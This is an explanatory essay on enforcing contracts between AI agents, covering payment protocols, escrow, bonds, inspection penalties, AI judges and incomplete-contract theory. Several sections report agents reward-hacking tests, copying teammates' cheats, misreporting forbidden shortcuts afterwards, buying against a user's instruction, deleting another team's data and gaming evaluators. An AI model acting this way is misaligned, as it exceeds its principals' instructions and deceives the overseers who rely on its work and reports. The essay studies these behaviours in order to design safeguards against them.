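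Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. If the retailer had required an AP2 mandate, it should have refused the order, since the user had signed none. But if the agent had misstated the request as permission to buy, and the user had signed without noticing, the signature would count against the user. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the firms involved.

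AP2 records the purchase and the authority for it. The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger announced in June 2026, records the terms. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms before it commits and computes a fingerprint from them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It compares this with the fingerprint quoted for the deal. If they match and the agent goes ahead, the payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its own copy, so neither has to trust the other's files. The terms can also specify which country's law applies and where to take a dispute.

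The association states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". It proves what the parties agreed, but it does not show that the seller's work was good or set aside any money to cover the buyer's promise. Even if perfect records raised the supplier's chance of collecting from 60% to 100%, the buyer with 10 would lose only 10 by not paying, and it would keep 15.

### Putting money behind the promise

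Legal Context Protocol leaves enforcement for users to add. Its *Level 4* lists arbitration and escrow among the options. For large numbers of small deals, where a later dispute would cost too much, it suggests that trusted software compare what a party promised with what it delivered, before or around the time the payment settles.

With escrow, the aquarium would deposit the 15 before the supplier spends its 8 on adapting the tool. The supplier could then be paid even if the aquarium's agent had no other assets or disappeared the next day. But escrow secures only the price. If the supplier never delivers, the aquarium gets its 15 back but no compensation for tanks that stood empty while it waited. The aquarium also can't use the money while it is in escrow, and someone has to decide whether the supplier has done the work.

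A bond, which is a deposit that a party loses if it breaks the contract, can give the supplier a reason to deliver. In the dataset deal, the buyer paid 6 in advance and the data cost 3 to produce, so the seller gained 3 by sending nothing. If the platform catches 75% of such failures, a bond of 4 is just enough to offset that gain, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. The bond has to be larger if the platform also wrongly takes it from some sellers that deliver. If this happens to 5% of them, a seller with a bond of B gets 3 - 0.05B on average if it delivers and 6 - 0.75B if it doesn't. Delivering is at least as good when 0.7B ≥ 3, so the bond has to be at least about 4.3.

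Because an agent is software, it can also run many copies of itself and make ten such deals at once. If a single bond of 4.3 backs all of them, the seller can cheat all ten buyers, gaining 30 and losing at most 4.3. The platform therefore has to reserve a separate bond for each open deal, which protects the buyers but shuts out honest agents that have little money.

Insurance needs less cash up front. If 2% of buyers default on a debt of 15, an insurer can cover the average loss for 0.3 per deal (0.02 × 15), plus its own costs. The supplier then gets paid, but a buyer that defaults still keeps the 15. Insurance deters breach only if the insurer can recover the money from the buyer, charge it more next time or refuse to cover it. An insurer may do this better than a single supplier, because it sees many deals and can demand safeguards before covering an agent. For sellers, Mastercard's guarantee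 of payment on its agent network works similarly.

A platform can prevent some breaches as well as punish them. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design, especially the separation between a client that makes requests and a server that answers them, can address several concerns about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. An employee with a company card can overspend and face the consequences afterwards, whereas a server can refuse any payment above an agent's limit, even if the agent has no assets and nobody knows who owns it. But the server controls only what passes through it. If agents settle their transactions elsewhere, the platform can only expel them, which deters cheating only if access is worth more than the gain from cheating and the agents cannot easily return under new names.

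Self-executing code, often called a smart contract, can hold money in escrow or as a bond and pay it out without either party's approval. The coded chip contracts in CT-Bench worked similarly. Such code suits deals between strangers because it needs only control of the money, not the identity of whoever deposited it. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law warns that the term "self-executing" can be confusing, because the code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. If an error in the code sends money to the wrong party, a court may find that the agreed terms required something else, but the injured party then has to find the recipient and recover the money, which the code was meant to make unnecessary.

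The code also cannot move money it does not control. If it pays for the dataset as soon as a file arrives, a seller can send made-up prices and get the 6 without spending the 3 to collect real ones.

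## Outcomes that nobody can verify

Escrow doesn't protect a buyer from made-up prices, because someone still has to decide whether the work is good enough to pay for. What a contract can do about bad work depends on what is hidden and from whom.

### Hidden effort, hidden quality and quality that nobody can prove

Suppose a firm's agent hires a second agent to summarise the research on a new coating. The first agent sees the summary but can't tell whether the second read forty papers in full or only their abstracts, a problem called hidden effort. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but its operator pays for computing and can save money by running a cheaper model or stopping early. Developers or advertisers may also influence an agent's work in ways its user cannot detect, as Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

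A contract can still reward hidden effort if the effort affects something the enforcer can check later. Suppose the summary ends with a prediction of whether the coating will pass a laboratory test. Careful reading costs the supplier 3 and raises the chance of a correct prediction from 50% to 90%. A bonus of 7.5 for a correct prediction is just enough to cover the cost of careful reading, because it raises the expected bonus by 0.4 × 7.5 = 3. But a careful supplier receives 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 on average for work that costs 3. The client could recover the difference by charging the supplier 3.75 in advance, but not if the supplier has no money.

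A security audit is harder to contract for, because the client can't observe either the auditing agent's effort or the quality of the result. If the agent reports no serious flaws, the client can't tell whether the system is sound or the audit was careless, and it may not find out for years.

The client may be able to see the quality of a code change. Suppose an agent adds a feature that passes every test, but pastes the same block of code into nine files. Both sides can see that the code will be hard to maintain, while the platform sees only the test results. The quality is observable but not verifiable, like the fit of the aquarium's tool. Since both parties know the truth, a contract might be designed to make them reveal it. That cannot work for the audit, because the client does not know the truth.

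### Buyers who do not know what they need

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the sellers could tell which. A thorough treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a quick one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stayed out of the market got 1.6. An auditor that learns whether a system needs a deep review or a quick scan is in a similar position to the sellers.

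Without rules, a self-interested seller always gives the quick treatment and charges the price of the thorough one. Buyers expect this, and competition pushes that price down to 3. A buyer then gets 0.5 × 10 - 3 = 2 on average and a seller gets 1, for a market total of 12.

Now suppose buyers can verify which treatment they received, so the seller must charge the matching price. In theory, the seller then charges 3 for the quick treatment and 7 for the thorough one. It earns 1 from either, so it has no reason to give the wrong one, and the market total doubles to 24.

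The language models fell well short of this. In markets that lasted one round, trade largely broke down even when buyers could verify the treatment, unless the researchers had told sellers to value the total gain. Over 16 rounds, most buyers entered, but verification brought no improvement over a market without rules, and sellers who weren't told to care about others kept cheating. Buyers looked at whether prices were low and ignored the incentives that the two profit margins gave the seller.

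Liability worked better, and trade recovered even in a single round when the rules obliged sellers to solve the buyer's problem. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of market, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), all the buyers entered the market under liability, but sellers always overcharged unless the researchers had given them an aversion to unequal outcomes. Liability also requires someone to establish whether the problem was solved, and nobody can do that for a security audit that found nothing.

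### How large a penalty inspection needs

When checking every job costs too much, the enforcer can check a random sample and punish bad work heavily. Suppose an agent saves 30 by shirking and the enforcer inspects one job in ten. If inspections are always right, the penalty must be at least 30/0.1 = 300 to deter shirking.

Real checkers make mistakes in both directions. Let s be what the agent saves by shirking, p the chance of an inspection, d the share of bad work that the checker catches, e the share of good work that it wrongly fails, and F the penalty. A shirker then pays p × d × F on average, and an honest agent pays p × e × F. Honest work is at least as profitable when

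F ≥ s / (p × (d - e))

If one job in ten is inspected, and the checker catches 80% of bad work and wrongly fails 10% of good work, the penalty must be at least 30/(0.1 × 0.7), or about 429. An honest agent then loses 0.1 × 0.1 × 429, or about 4.3 per job on average, and will add that to its price. The table gives the same calculation for other checkers at the same inspection rate.

| Bad work caught | Good work wrongly failed | Smallest penalty that works | Honest agent's average loss per job |
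|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 300 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 429 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 40% | 750 | 30 |
| 60% | 40% | 1,500 | 60 |

With the last checker, honest agents lose twice as much in penalties as they would save by shirking, so the client might do better to accept poor work at a lower price. If the checker fails good and bad work equally often, no penalty is large enough to deter shirking.

The honest agent's loss per job is s × e/(d - e). This does not depend on p, so inspecting more jobs does not reduce it, and only a more accurate checker can. In the 80%-and-10% case, inspecting every job would cut the smallest penalty from 429 to 43, but honest agents would still lose 4.3 per job.

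More frequent inspection helps when suppliers have little to lose. If an inspection costs 20, checking one job in ten adds 2 to the cost of each job. But if a supplier can lose at most 100, the client must check 43% of jobs, which adds 8.6.

Someone must also have a reason to check the outcome. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which a seller gains 6 by passing off a poor product as a good one and 4 by selling a good one honestly. The seller vouches for quality with a deposit of 8, which it loses if a buyer successfully challenges a lie, leaving it at -2. A challenge costs the buyer 1, and being deceived costs it 4. If buyers successfully challenge a quarter of lies, lying earns no more than honesty on average, because 6 - 0.25 × 8 = 4. But a buyer that expects every seller to be honest has no reason to pay for a challenge. Once buyers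 stop challenging, lying is again more profitable, so the platform may have to fund some random checks itself.

### Work that the test leaves out

Rewarding the part of a job that a test covers can make the rest worse. Suppose a supplier has ten hours for a code change. It spends *a* hours on features that the client's tests cover and *b* hours on security, which they don't. The change is worth 2 × min(a, b) to the client, because a feature is useless if it leaks customer data or doesn't run.

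If the client pays for each tested unit, the supplier puts all ten hours into tested work, and the result is worth 2 × min(10, 0) = 0. If the client pays a flat sum for the ten hours, the supplier earns the same however it divides them. It then has no reason to refuse a request to spend five hours on each part, which makes the change worth 10.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that rewarding work the client can measure draws effort away from work the client can't. The best reward for the measurable work may therefore be small or zero, even though paying for it would be easy. In the example, a bonus of one cent per tested unit is enough to shift all ten hours to the tested work.

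Flat pay gives the supplier no reason to refuse the even split, but no financial reason to choose it either. The client also has to verify that the supplier worked the ten hours. A meter can record computing time, but not whether the agent used it well. The client could instead divide the job, paying one agent by the tested unit for five hours of features and another a flat sum for five hours of security. Neither agent could then earn more by neglecting one part for the other. Hiring a second software agent may be cheap, but the security work would be as hard to verify as before.

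### Agents that pass the check without doing the work

In the multitask example, the supplier does the tested work. An agent may also pass the test without doing that work, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

How often this happens varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The developer doesn't reliably predict the rate, since two newer Google models scored 8.0% and 18.6%. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and a contract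 that paid for free space would have rewarded the deletion.

Payment rules can encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could submit correct code and fail, or report the test. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The added sentence resembles a contract clause that promises payment for any code that passes the client's tests.

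Catching cheats did not stop agents from cheating. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in a shared record, which labelled it as rejected in nearly every case. The inspection condition assumes that agents weigh the chance of getting caught, but many of these agents seem to have copied whatever looked like a working method. By contrast, even when the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

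Clear warnings reduce cheating, but not enough for a client to rely on them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. A client paying $10 per pass would therefore have spent $415 on a hundred tasks for 26 real solutions, or about $16 each. A prompt that listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned.

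A client also can't rely on asking an agent whether it did anything wrong. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* covers tests of five models by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the testers asked afterwards about the forbidden shortcuts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases.

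### Automatic tests that are harder to game

A supplier can't tailor its work to tests it has never seen. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists hidden tests among the evidence that could determine a supplier's pay, along with records of what its program did, the client's acceptance and later audits. None of this evidence comes from the supplier's own report. But a client that reuses its hidden tests will gradually reveal them, especially if the supplier learns which ones it failed.

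Tests can also be wrong, and a contract that pays only for a pass would penalize the honest agents in Vaid's experiment. The contract could instead pay for either a pass or proof that a test is faulty. Someone would have to check that proof, but for a small piece of code this may be much easier than judging the whole job.

Some standards look precise but cannot be applied. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a code review contract that requires the agent to correctly identify 80% of the issues. Enforcing this requires knowing how many issues the code contains, and a client that already knew would have little need for the review.

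The client could address this problem by planting flaws of its own in the code. Suppose it plants ten and pays the auditor only if the auditor finds at least eight. A careful auditor that finds each flaw with probability 0.9 passes 93% of the time, while a careless one that finds each with probability 0.5 passes about 5% of the time. If carelessness saves the auditor 30, a penalty of about 34 for failing is enough to deter it, provided the client runs the test on every job. The calculation assumes that the auditor cannot tell planted flaws from real ones and that its chances of finding different flaws are independent. An agent that learned to recognise the planted flaws could pass without finding any real ones.

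### An AI judge that releases the money

For a research summary there is no list of tests to run, but another AI model can read it and decide. *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), shows how such a decision could control an escrow:

1. The client creates a job with a deadline and names an evaluator, which can be another agent, a program or the client itself.
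2. The client pays the agreed price into escrow and can no longer withdraw it alone.
3. The supplier submits a reference to its finished work.
4. The evaluator approves, which pays the supplier, or rejects, which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

The evaluator's decision is final because the standard has no procedure for disputes. If the evaluator does nothing, the client benefits, even when the work is good. If the client is also the evaluator, the supplier must again rely on the client's honesty. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for agents, limits this danger by guaranteeing the supplier half the agreed price and letting the client control the rest. Half the aquarium's price of 15 for the tool would be 7.5, slightly less than the 8 it costs to adapt.

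An independent evaluator needs incentives too. The example code for ERC-8183 allows for an evaluator's fee but pays it only when the evaluator approves the work, which rewards leniency. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that a supplier may bribe the evaluator or secretly own it, or that someone may register many evaluators to raise the chance that one gets the job. A developer in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* proposes assigning evaluators at random and requiring a deposit larger than what they could gain from corruption. Someone also has to audit the evaluators, and the inspection condition applies again. A supplier that saves 30 by shirking could pay a bribe of almost 30, so if audits expose one bribe in ten, the evaluator's deposit must be about 300.

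Even an honest judge makes mistakes, and its error rate depends heavily on the task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges in *Reliability without Validity*, collecting about 541,000 judgments. When one answer was objectively correct, the best judge agreed with the answer key 96% of the time and the worst 65%. On a benchmark of human experts' preferences, each of the 21 agreed with the experts between 79% and 85% of the time.

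Those last figures flatter the judges. If an expert approves 90% of all work and a judge approves 90% at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

The random judge scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on the experts' preferences, while the highest score on the questions with correct answers was 0.88.

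Verdicts are sometimes unpredictable more because of the standard than because of the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares AI judges with how well people agree with one another. On one benchmark, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 and people had 0.92, so a better judge could still help. On another, the judge had 0.62 and people only 0.56. If a contract requires something people disagree about this much, replacing the AI judge with a person won't make the verdicts much more predictable.

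An AI judge is usually cheap enough to check every job, so p can be 1. Suppose it fails 4% of good work and passes 4% of bad work. If an agent saves 30 by doing bad work, the penalty must be about 33 to deter it, and honest agents lose an average of 1.3 per job. If both error rates are 20%, the penalty must be 50 and honest agents lose 10. A judge with 4% error rates could support many contracts for answers that are right or wrong. It would make more mistakes about taste or thoroughness, and honest suppliers would lose much more.

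These mistakes are also systematic. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites research in which AI judges tended to score leniently, which lowers the share of bad work they catch. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text they wrote themselves, so a supplier might gain by using the same model as the judge. Repeating the judgment may not reveal such a bias. Norman and colleagues found two models whose verdicts barely changed when repeated but depended strongly on which answer came first. This bias matters when a judge compares two bids, but not when it reads one piece of work alone.

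A supplier that can run the judge itself can also test drafts until one passes. Suppose the judge catches 80% of bad drafts, and its mistakes on different drafts are independent. If a supplier writes ten bad drafts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 - 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Keeping the judge secret would prevent this, but honest suppliers would know less about the standard they have to meet. Separating evidence from persuasion may also make a judge harder to manipulate. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proposes turning each supplier's report into a list of claims with their sources, so that unsupported persuasive language does not become official evidence.

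People can decide the cases that remain in doubt. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026) describes a proposal to hold payments in a self-executing contract and send disputes about quality to human reviewers. Human review may be worth paying for in a security audit, but not in a three-dollar job.

### Proofs of computation and data feeds

ERC-8183 also allows the evaluator to be a program that checks a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof lets a supplier show that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing the data it used. Secure hardware can serve a similar purpose by running the program in an isolated part of a chip that signs a record of what ran. According to CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, no such technique is yet a settled standard for commerce between agents.

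Either method could make a supplier's effort easier to verify. A client that paid for a summary by an expensive model could confirm that the supplier had not used a cheap one, and that the program had taken all forty papers as input. But the model could run as promised and still produce a summary that misrepresents the papers, so proof that it ran doesn't show that the summary is good. A proof can show that the work meets the contract's standard only if that standard is itself a program, such as a set of tests. The supplier could then prove that its code passes before handing it over.

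A proof also cannot show that the input was true. If the dataset seller invents its prices and runs the agreed program on them, the proof will still be valid. A self-executing contract needs a data feed, a service that reports facts from outside the blockchain, to check such facts. A feed could record 20 randomly chosen prices from the retailer's website each day, and the program could compare them with the seller's file. If the seller had invented a tenth of its prices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 - 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With three independent feeds and a majority rule, one dishonest feed could not change the result.

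For the aquarium's tool, the feed might come from a pressure sensor that detects leaks where the unit meets the filter collars. The contract could then set the price at 15 if the tool fits and 5 if it doesn't. But the sensor would be in the aquarium's wall, so the buyer could loosen a seal to get the adapted tool for 5.

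## Events the contract did not foresee

Suppose a tamper-proof sensor reports whether the aquarium's tool fits, and the contract sets the price at 15 if it does and 5 if it doesn't. Halfway through the work, the aquarium replaces its tanks. The supplier finishes a tool that would have fitted the old filter collars, the sensor reports that it doesn't fit the new ones, and the program pays 5. The supplier ends with 5 - 8 = -3, although it did exactly what the buyer ordered. This happened because the contract had no term for new tanks, even though nobody lied and the enforcer made no mistake.

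### Why an event is missing from a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the explanations that economists and lawyers have given for gaps in contracts. One is that sometimes nobody thought of the event. For example, an agent might rent a weather feed for a year to plan deliveries, and neither side considers that the provider could split the region in two, so that the feed covers only half the delivery routes.

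Sometimes the parties think of an event, but a clause covering it would cost more than it would save. A clause that avoids a loss of L from an event with probability q is worth at most q × L. Suppose an agent labels images for $3, and corrupted files have a one in a thousand chance of causing a $2 loss. A clause about corrupted files is then worth at most a fifth of a cent. For the aquarium's tool, a 5% chance of wasting the $8,000 spent on adaptation makes a clause worth up to $400. Events can also combine, so ten things that may or may not happen give 1,024 possible situations, and twenty give more than a million.

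Other events are hard to describe in advance. A firm might want its agent to buy advertising space on any website except those that would embarrass the firm. Its staff would recognise such a site at once, and so might a court, but nobody can write a list of features that reliably identifies these sites. In *Undescribable Events*, Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003) compare this problem to defining hard-core pornography, of which Justice Potter Stewart said, "I know it when I see it". They also note that universities don't publish complete rules for granting tenure. A rule that counted papers in top journals would be clear, but it would often lead to the wrong decision. By contrast, the parties can easily describe the fit of the aquarium's tool but cannot prove it to a court.

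Finally, a party may leave an event out on purpose. If the aquarium already plans to replace its tanks, asking for a clause about new tanks would reveal the plan, and the supplier might raise its price. Both sides may also prefer a loose contract. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* treats a contract as a list of outcomes that the parties may choose from later. A long list keeps them flexible but can weaken their reasons to invest beforehand. Vague wording can also be deliberate. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, describes a traditional account in which parties choose between vague standards and precise rules by weighing the cost of writing a contract against the cost of enforcing it.

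### How courts fill gaps and why code cannot

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the contract has no terms for either case. A court can supply the missing terms. Some come from default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. For instance, under the commercial code that nearly every U.S. state has adopted for sales of goods, a court can excuse a seller if delivery becomes impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. Others are implied terms, which a court treats as part of the contract because the parties must have taken them for granted.

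In the aquarium case, a court could ask who knew about the new tanks, who could have stopped the work in time, and how similar firms handle such changes. It might make the aquarium pay for the work done before the change. Because both parties can roughly predict such a ruling, they can sign a contract with gaps.

A default rule can also encourage a party to share what it knows. If the rule makes the buyer bear the loss from new tanks, an aquarium that plans to replace its tanks has to raise the subject to get different terms, whereas it gains by keeping quiet if the supplier bears the loss.

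Code executes only the branches someone wrote, so it cannot infer what the parties would have wanted in a case they overlooked. It still produces a result in such a case, which can hide the gap. For example, the automatic refund in ERC-8183 protects a client whose supplier never delivers, but it also pays a client that already has the finished work if the evaluator's server fails on the last day.

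A programmer can add a branch that freezes the money and sends unusual cases to a person or an AI judge to decide. An AI judge can consider what the parties would have agreed to, but the parties need to be able to predict its decision. Past rulings and trade customs guide courts, while a model's answer may change with the next update. Parties can also rely too much on a loosely worded agreement, as the models in CT-Bench did.

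### An AI objective as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a similar gap can appear between an AI system and the people who built it. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which does the job of a contract by setting the system's reward, a number, for each action in each situation. Designers leave things out for much the same reasons that contract writers do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect them by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

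The paper's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. Suppose the robot gets 1 point per box and can move 60 boxes in an hour by knocking over the vase or 50 by going around it, so it earns more by breaking the vase. If the owner values each box at 1 point and the vase at 30, the owner gets 60 - 30 = 30 points when the robot breaks the vase and 50 when it goes around.

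A human worker paid for each box they carry would go around a vase in the way, even if the contract didn't mention vases. The worker expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing future jobs or feeling ashamed. In effect, the contract has an unwritten term that takes away the gain from breaking the vase.

Adding a rule against breaking things would not solve the general problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, and then few people would care if the vase broke. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems need to be able to predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation, and to weigh that prediction when choosing what to do.

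When a principal delegates a task, its instructions are also an incomplete contract. If the aquarium tells its agent to get the adapted tool as cheaply as possible, the agent may look for an excuse not to pay, because the instruction gives no value to the aquarium's reputation among suppliers. The supplier can't see this gap because it sees only the contract between the two agents. The aquarium could tell its agent to deal fairly, but a strong reward for low prices might still outweigh that instruction, much as a bonus for tested features drew work away from security.

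Today's language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they probably know more about vases than the robots discussed in the 2018 paper. Acting on that knowledge seems harder. Many of the agents in Vaid's experiment cheated even though their instructions forbade it.

### Would cheap drafting make contracts complete?

If high costs explain most gaps, AI might remove them. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, considers this possibility. The argument has four premises:

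1. Contracts have gaps mainly because it costs too much to think of possible events and write terms for them.
2. Language models can do this work at almost no cost.
3. When terms are this cheap, the parties will write one for every event that matters.
4. An enforcer will be able to apply those terms.

If all four are true, contracts between AI agents will be nearly complete. Rinehart doubts several of them. Computing limits may prevent agents from specifying every event, and courts may not accept data logs or a model's explanations as proof of a breach. State laws also forbid non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others, and Rinehart thinks these laws would apply to an agent that drafts a contract for its user. This last obstacle may be temporary, because legislatures can change licensing rules and most states already recognise contracts formed by software.

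Some events may be impossible to describe in a contract, however much the parties spend on drafting it. In a model by Al-Najjar and colleagues, each possible state of the world is an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and a contract can mention any finite number of them. The parties know how likely such an event is, and a court can tell afterwards whether it happened. But the states in which it happens are so finely scattered that no finite list of features helps to predict it.

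A simpler case shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose an event happens whenever an odd number of twenty independent conditions hold, each with a 50% chance. A contract that tracks nineteen of them predicts the event no better than a coin toss, because the twentieth always determines whether the total is odd. Here the parties can add the missing condition, but in the model no finite number of additions is enough.

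A contract can be worthless if the parties cannot describe the relevant event in advance. Suppose one firm receives 100 if an event happens and another receives 100 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Both dislike risk and would rather have 50 for certain. If each values money by its square root, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each firm, the same as a certain payment of 25. But the firms cannot describe the event that should trigger a payment between them. Payments tied to anything they can describe would only add risk, so the best finite contract has no payments.

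The result depends on unusual assumptions. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, had already modelled contracts as algorithms and found that this alone does not make them incomplete. With a continuous range of states and ordinary probabilities, the parties can usually get as close as they like to the ideal contract by adding detail. The later model instead assigns probability zero to each state on an infinite list, although together the states have probability one. Al-Najjar and colleagues show that any model of undescribable events needs this feature. They therefore prove that such events are possible in theory, but not that they are common in practice.

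More ordinary limits on computation can also leave gaps in a contract. Anderlini and Felli find that contracts become incomplete if the parties must also use an algorithm to choose among them. *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (2000) reaches the same conclusion when complexity is costly. Both conditions seem to apply to AI agents, because they are programs and their computing time costs money.

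In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) argues that risk-averse parties who cannot describe every possible event in advance can still do as well as if they could, provided they can foresee the probabilities of their possible payoffs. Schemes of this kind usually rely on the parties to report afterwards what happened, so they work only if the parties can be made to tell the truth.

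### Why even small drafting costs leave contracts coarse

Parties may also choose imprecise terms even when they could describe everything. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, study a buyer who hires a contractor. The contractor chooses any level of effort from 0 to 1, and only the contractor knows its own productivity. To enforce a contract, the buyer needs evidence that distinguishes one level of effort from another. The buyer pays front-end costs before the work starts, to anticipate cases and write terms that a court can apply, and back-end costs afterwards, to prove what happened.

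The paper proves that any front-end cost, however small, makes the best contract coarse, meaning that it separates only a finite number of effort levels. This holds even though an infinitely detailed contract would have a finite cost. If there are only back-end costs, however large, the best contract has infinitely many levels unless the buyer wants only the highest or lowest effort.

To see why, suppose the contract treats a range of effort of width t as a single level. Splitting the range in half requires the contract to separate every action in the lower half from every action in the upper half, so the drafting cost is proportional to t/2 × t/2, and therefore to t². The benefit grows at most in proportion to t³, because a narrower range affects fewer contractors and changes the effort of each by less. If the cost is 0.01t² and the benefit is t³, splitting the range is worthwhile only when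 t is above 0.01. Making drafting ten times cheaper lowers this threshold to 0.001, but the threshold stays above zero as long as drafting costs anything.

For one class of procurement contracts, Corrao and colleagues work out the best number of levels, which is always within one of

1 + β² / (12 × α × κ)

where κ is the front-end cost, β measures how quickly extra effort becomes harder, and α measures how strongly productivity affects the contractor's costs. If α and β are both 1 and κ is 1/32, the formula gives about 3.7, and the best contract has four levels. The contractor can do anything within its level without provably breaking the contract, so it does the least that the level allows.

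If AI cuts the front-end cost to a tenth, the best number of levels rises from 4 to 28, and if it cuts the cost to a hundredth, the best number is 268. The buyer's loss from having levels instead of a continuous scale is proportional to the square of the gap between levels. Going from 4 levels to 28 shrinks the gap from 1/3 to 1/27, which cuts the loss by a factor of 81. The theorem therefore rules out a complete contract but allows a nearly complete one. Rinehart also reads it as a reason to expect more precise contracts if AI makes drafting cheaper.

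How far the costs will fall is uncertain. Front-end costs include deciding what each party should do in each case and finding words that a court will read the same way. A model can write a clause in a second without doing either. The number of levels in the formula also doesn't depend on how much the buyer gains from effort. This may help explain why even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "good faith".

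Making contracts easier to draft also doesn't give the aquarium a reason to reveal its plans. The supplier's agent could easily ask about new tanks and request a clause that covers them, but only if it thought to ask.

### ContractSim: a catering contract under uncertainty

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether language models write such clauses when writing them takes almost no effort. It introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language and then carry out their contract. The customer has $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta dish and one soup in each of five production weeks, which alternate with six payment weeks. The caterer buys the ingredients, and only the caterer knows how their prices and deliveries may vary.

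The researchers varied this uncertainty. In the simplest version, the ingredients for a pizza always cost $4. In the most uncertain versions, they cost $6 on average and about a quarter of each order failed to arrive, so a pizza cost roughly $8 before counting spoilage. In one of these versions, a pizza was worth $12 to the customer, so a deal could still be profitable, but not if the agents made many mistakes.

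Clauses for shortfalls could help. Suppose a caterer promises three pizzas at $10 each but receives ingredients for only two. Without such a clause, the caterer has broken the contract, but a clause that cuts the next payment by $10 would let the deal continue. The researchers could also evaluate clauses that moved the missing pizza to a later week, replaced it with other dishes of equal value, or ended the deal after a breach.

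Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every combination of roles, three times in each of six environments. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, but in about 15% of those agreements at least one side could expect to do worse than if it had walked away. In four of the environments, all nine pairings reached terms that benefited both sides on average. In the two environments with high uncertainty, only three pairings did so in one and seven in the other.

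These failures were avoidable, since a simple negotiating program that began with high demands and gradually lowered them found terms that benefited both sides, even under high uncertainty and without sharing private information. The language models often passed over a good offer and later accepted a worse one. When they played the caterer, they could not have reliably carried out between 11% and 31% of their own proposals.

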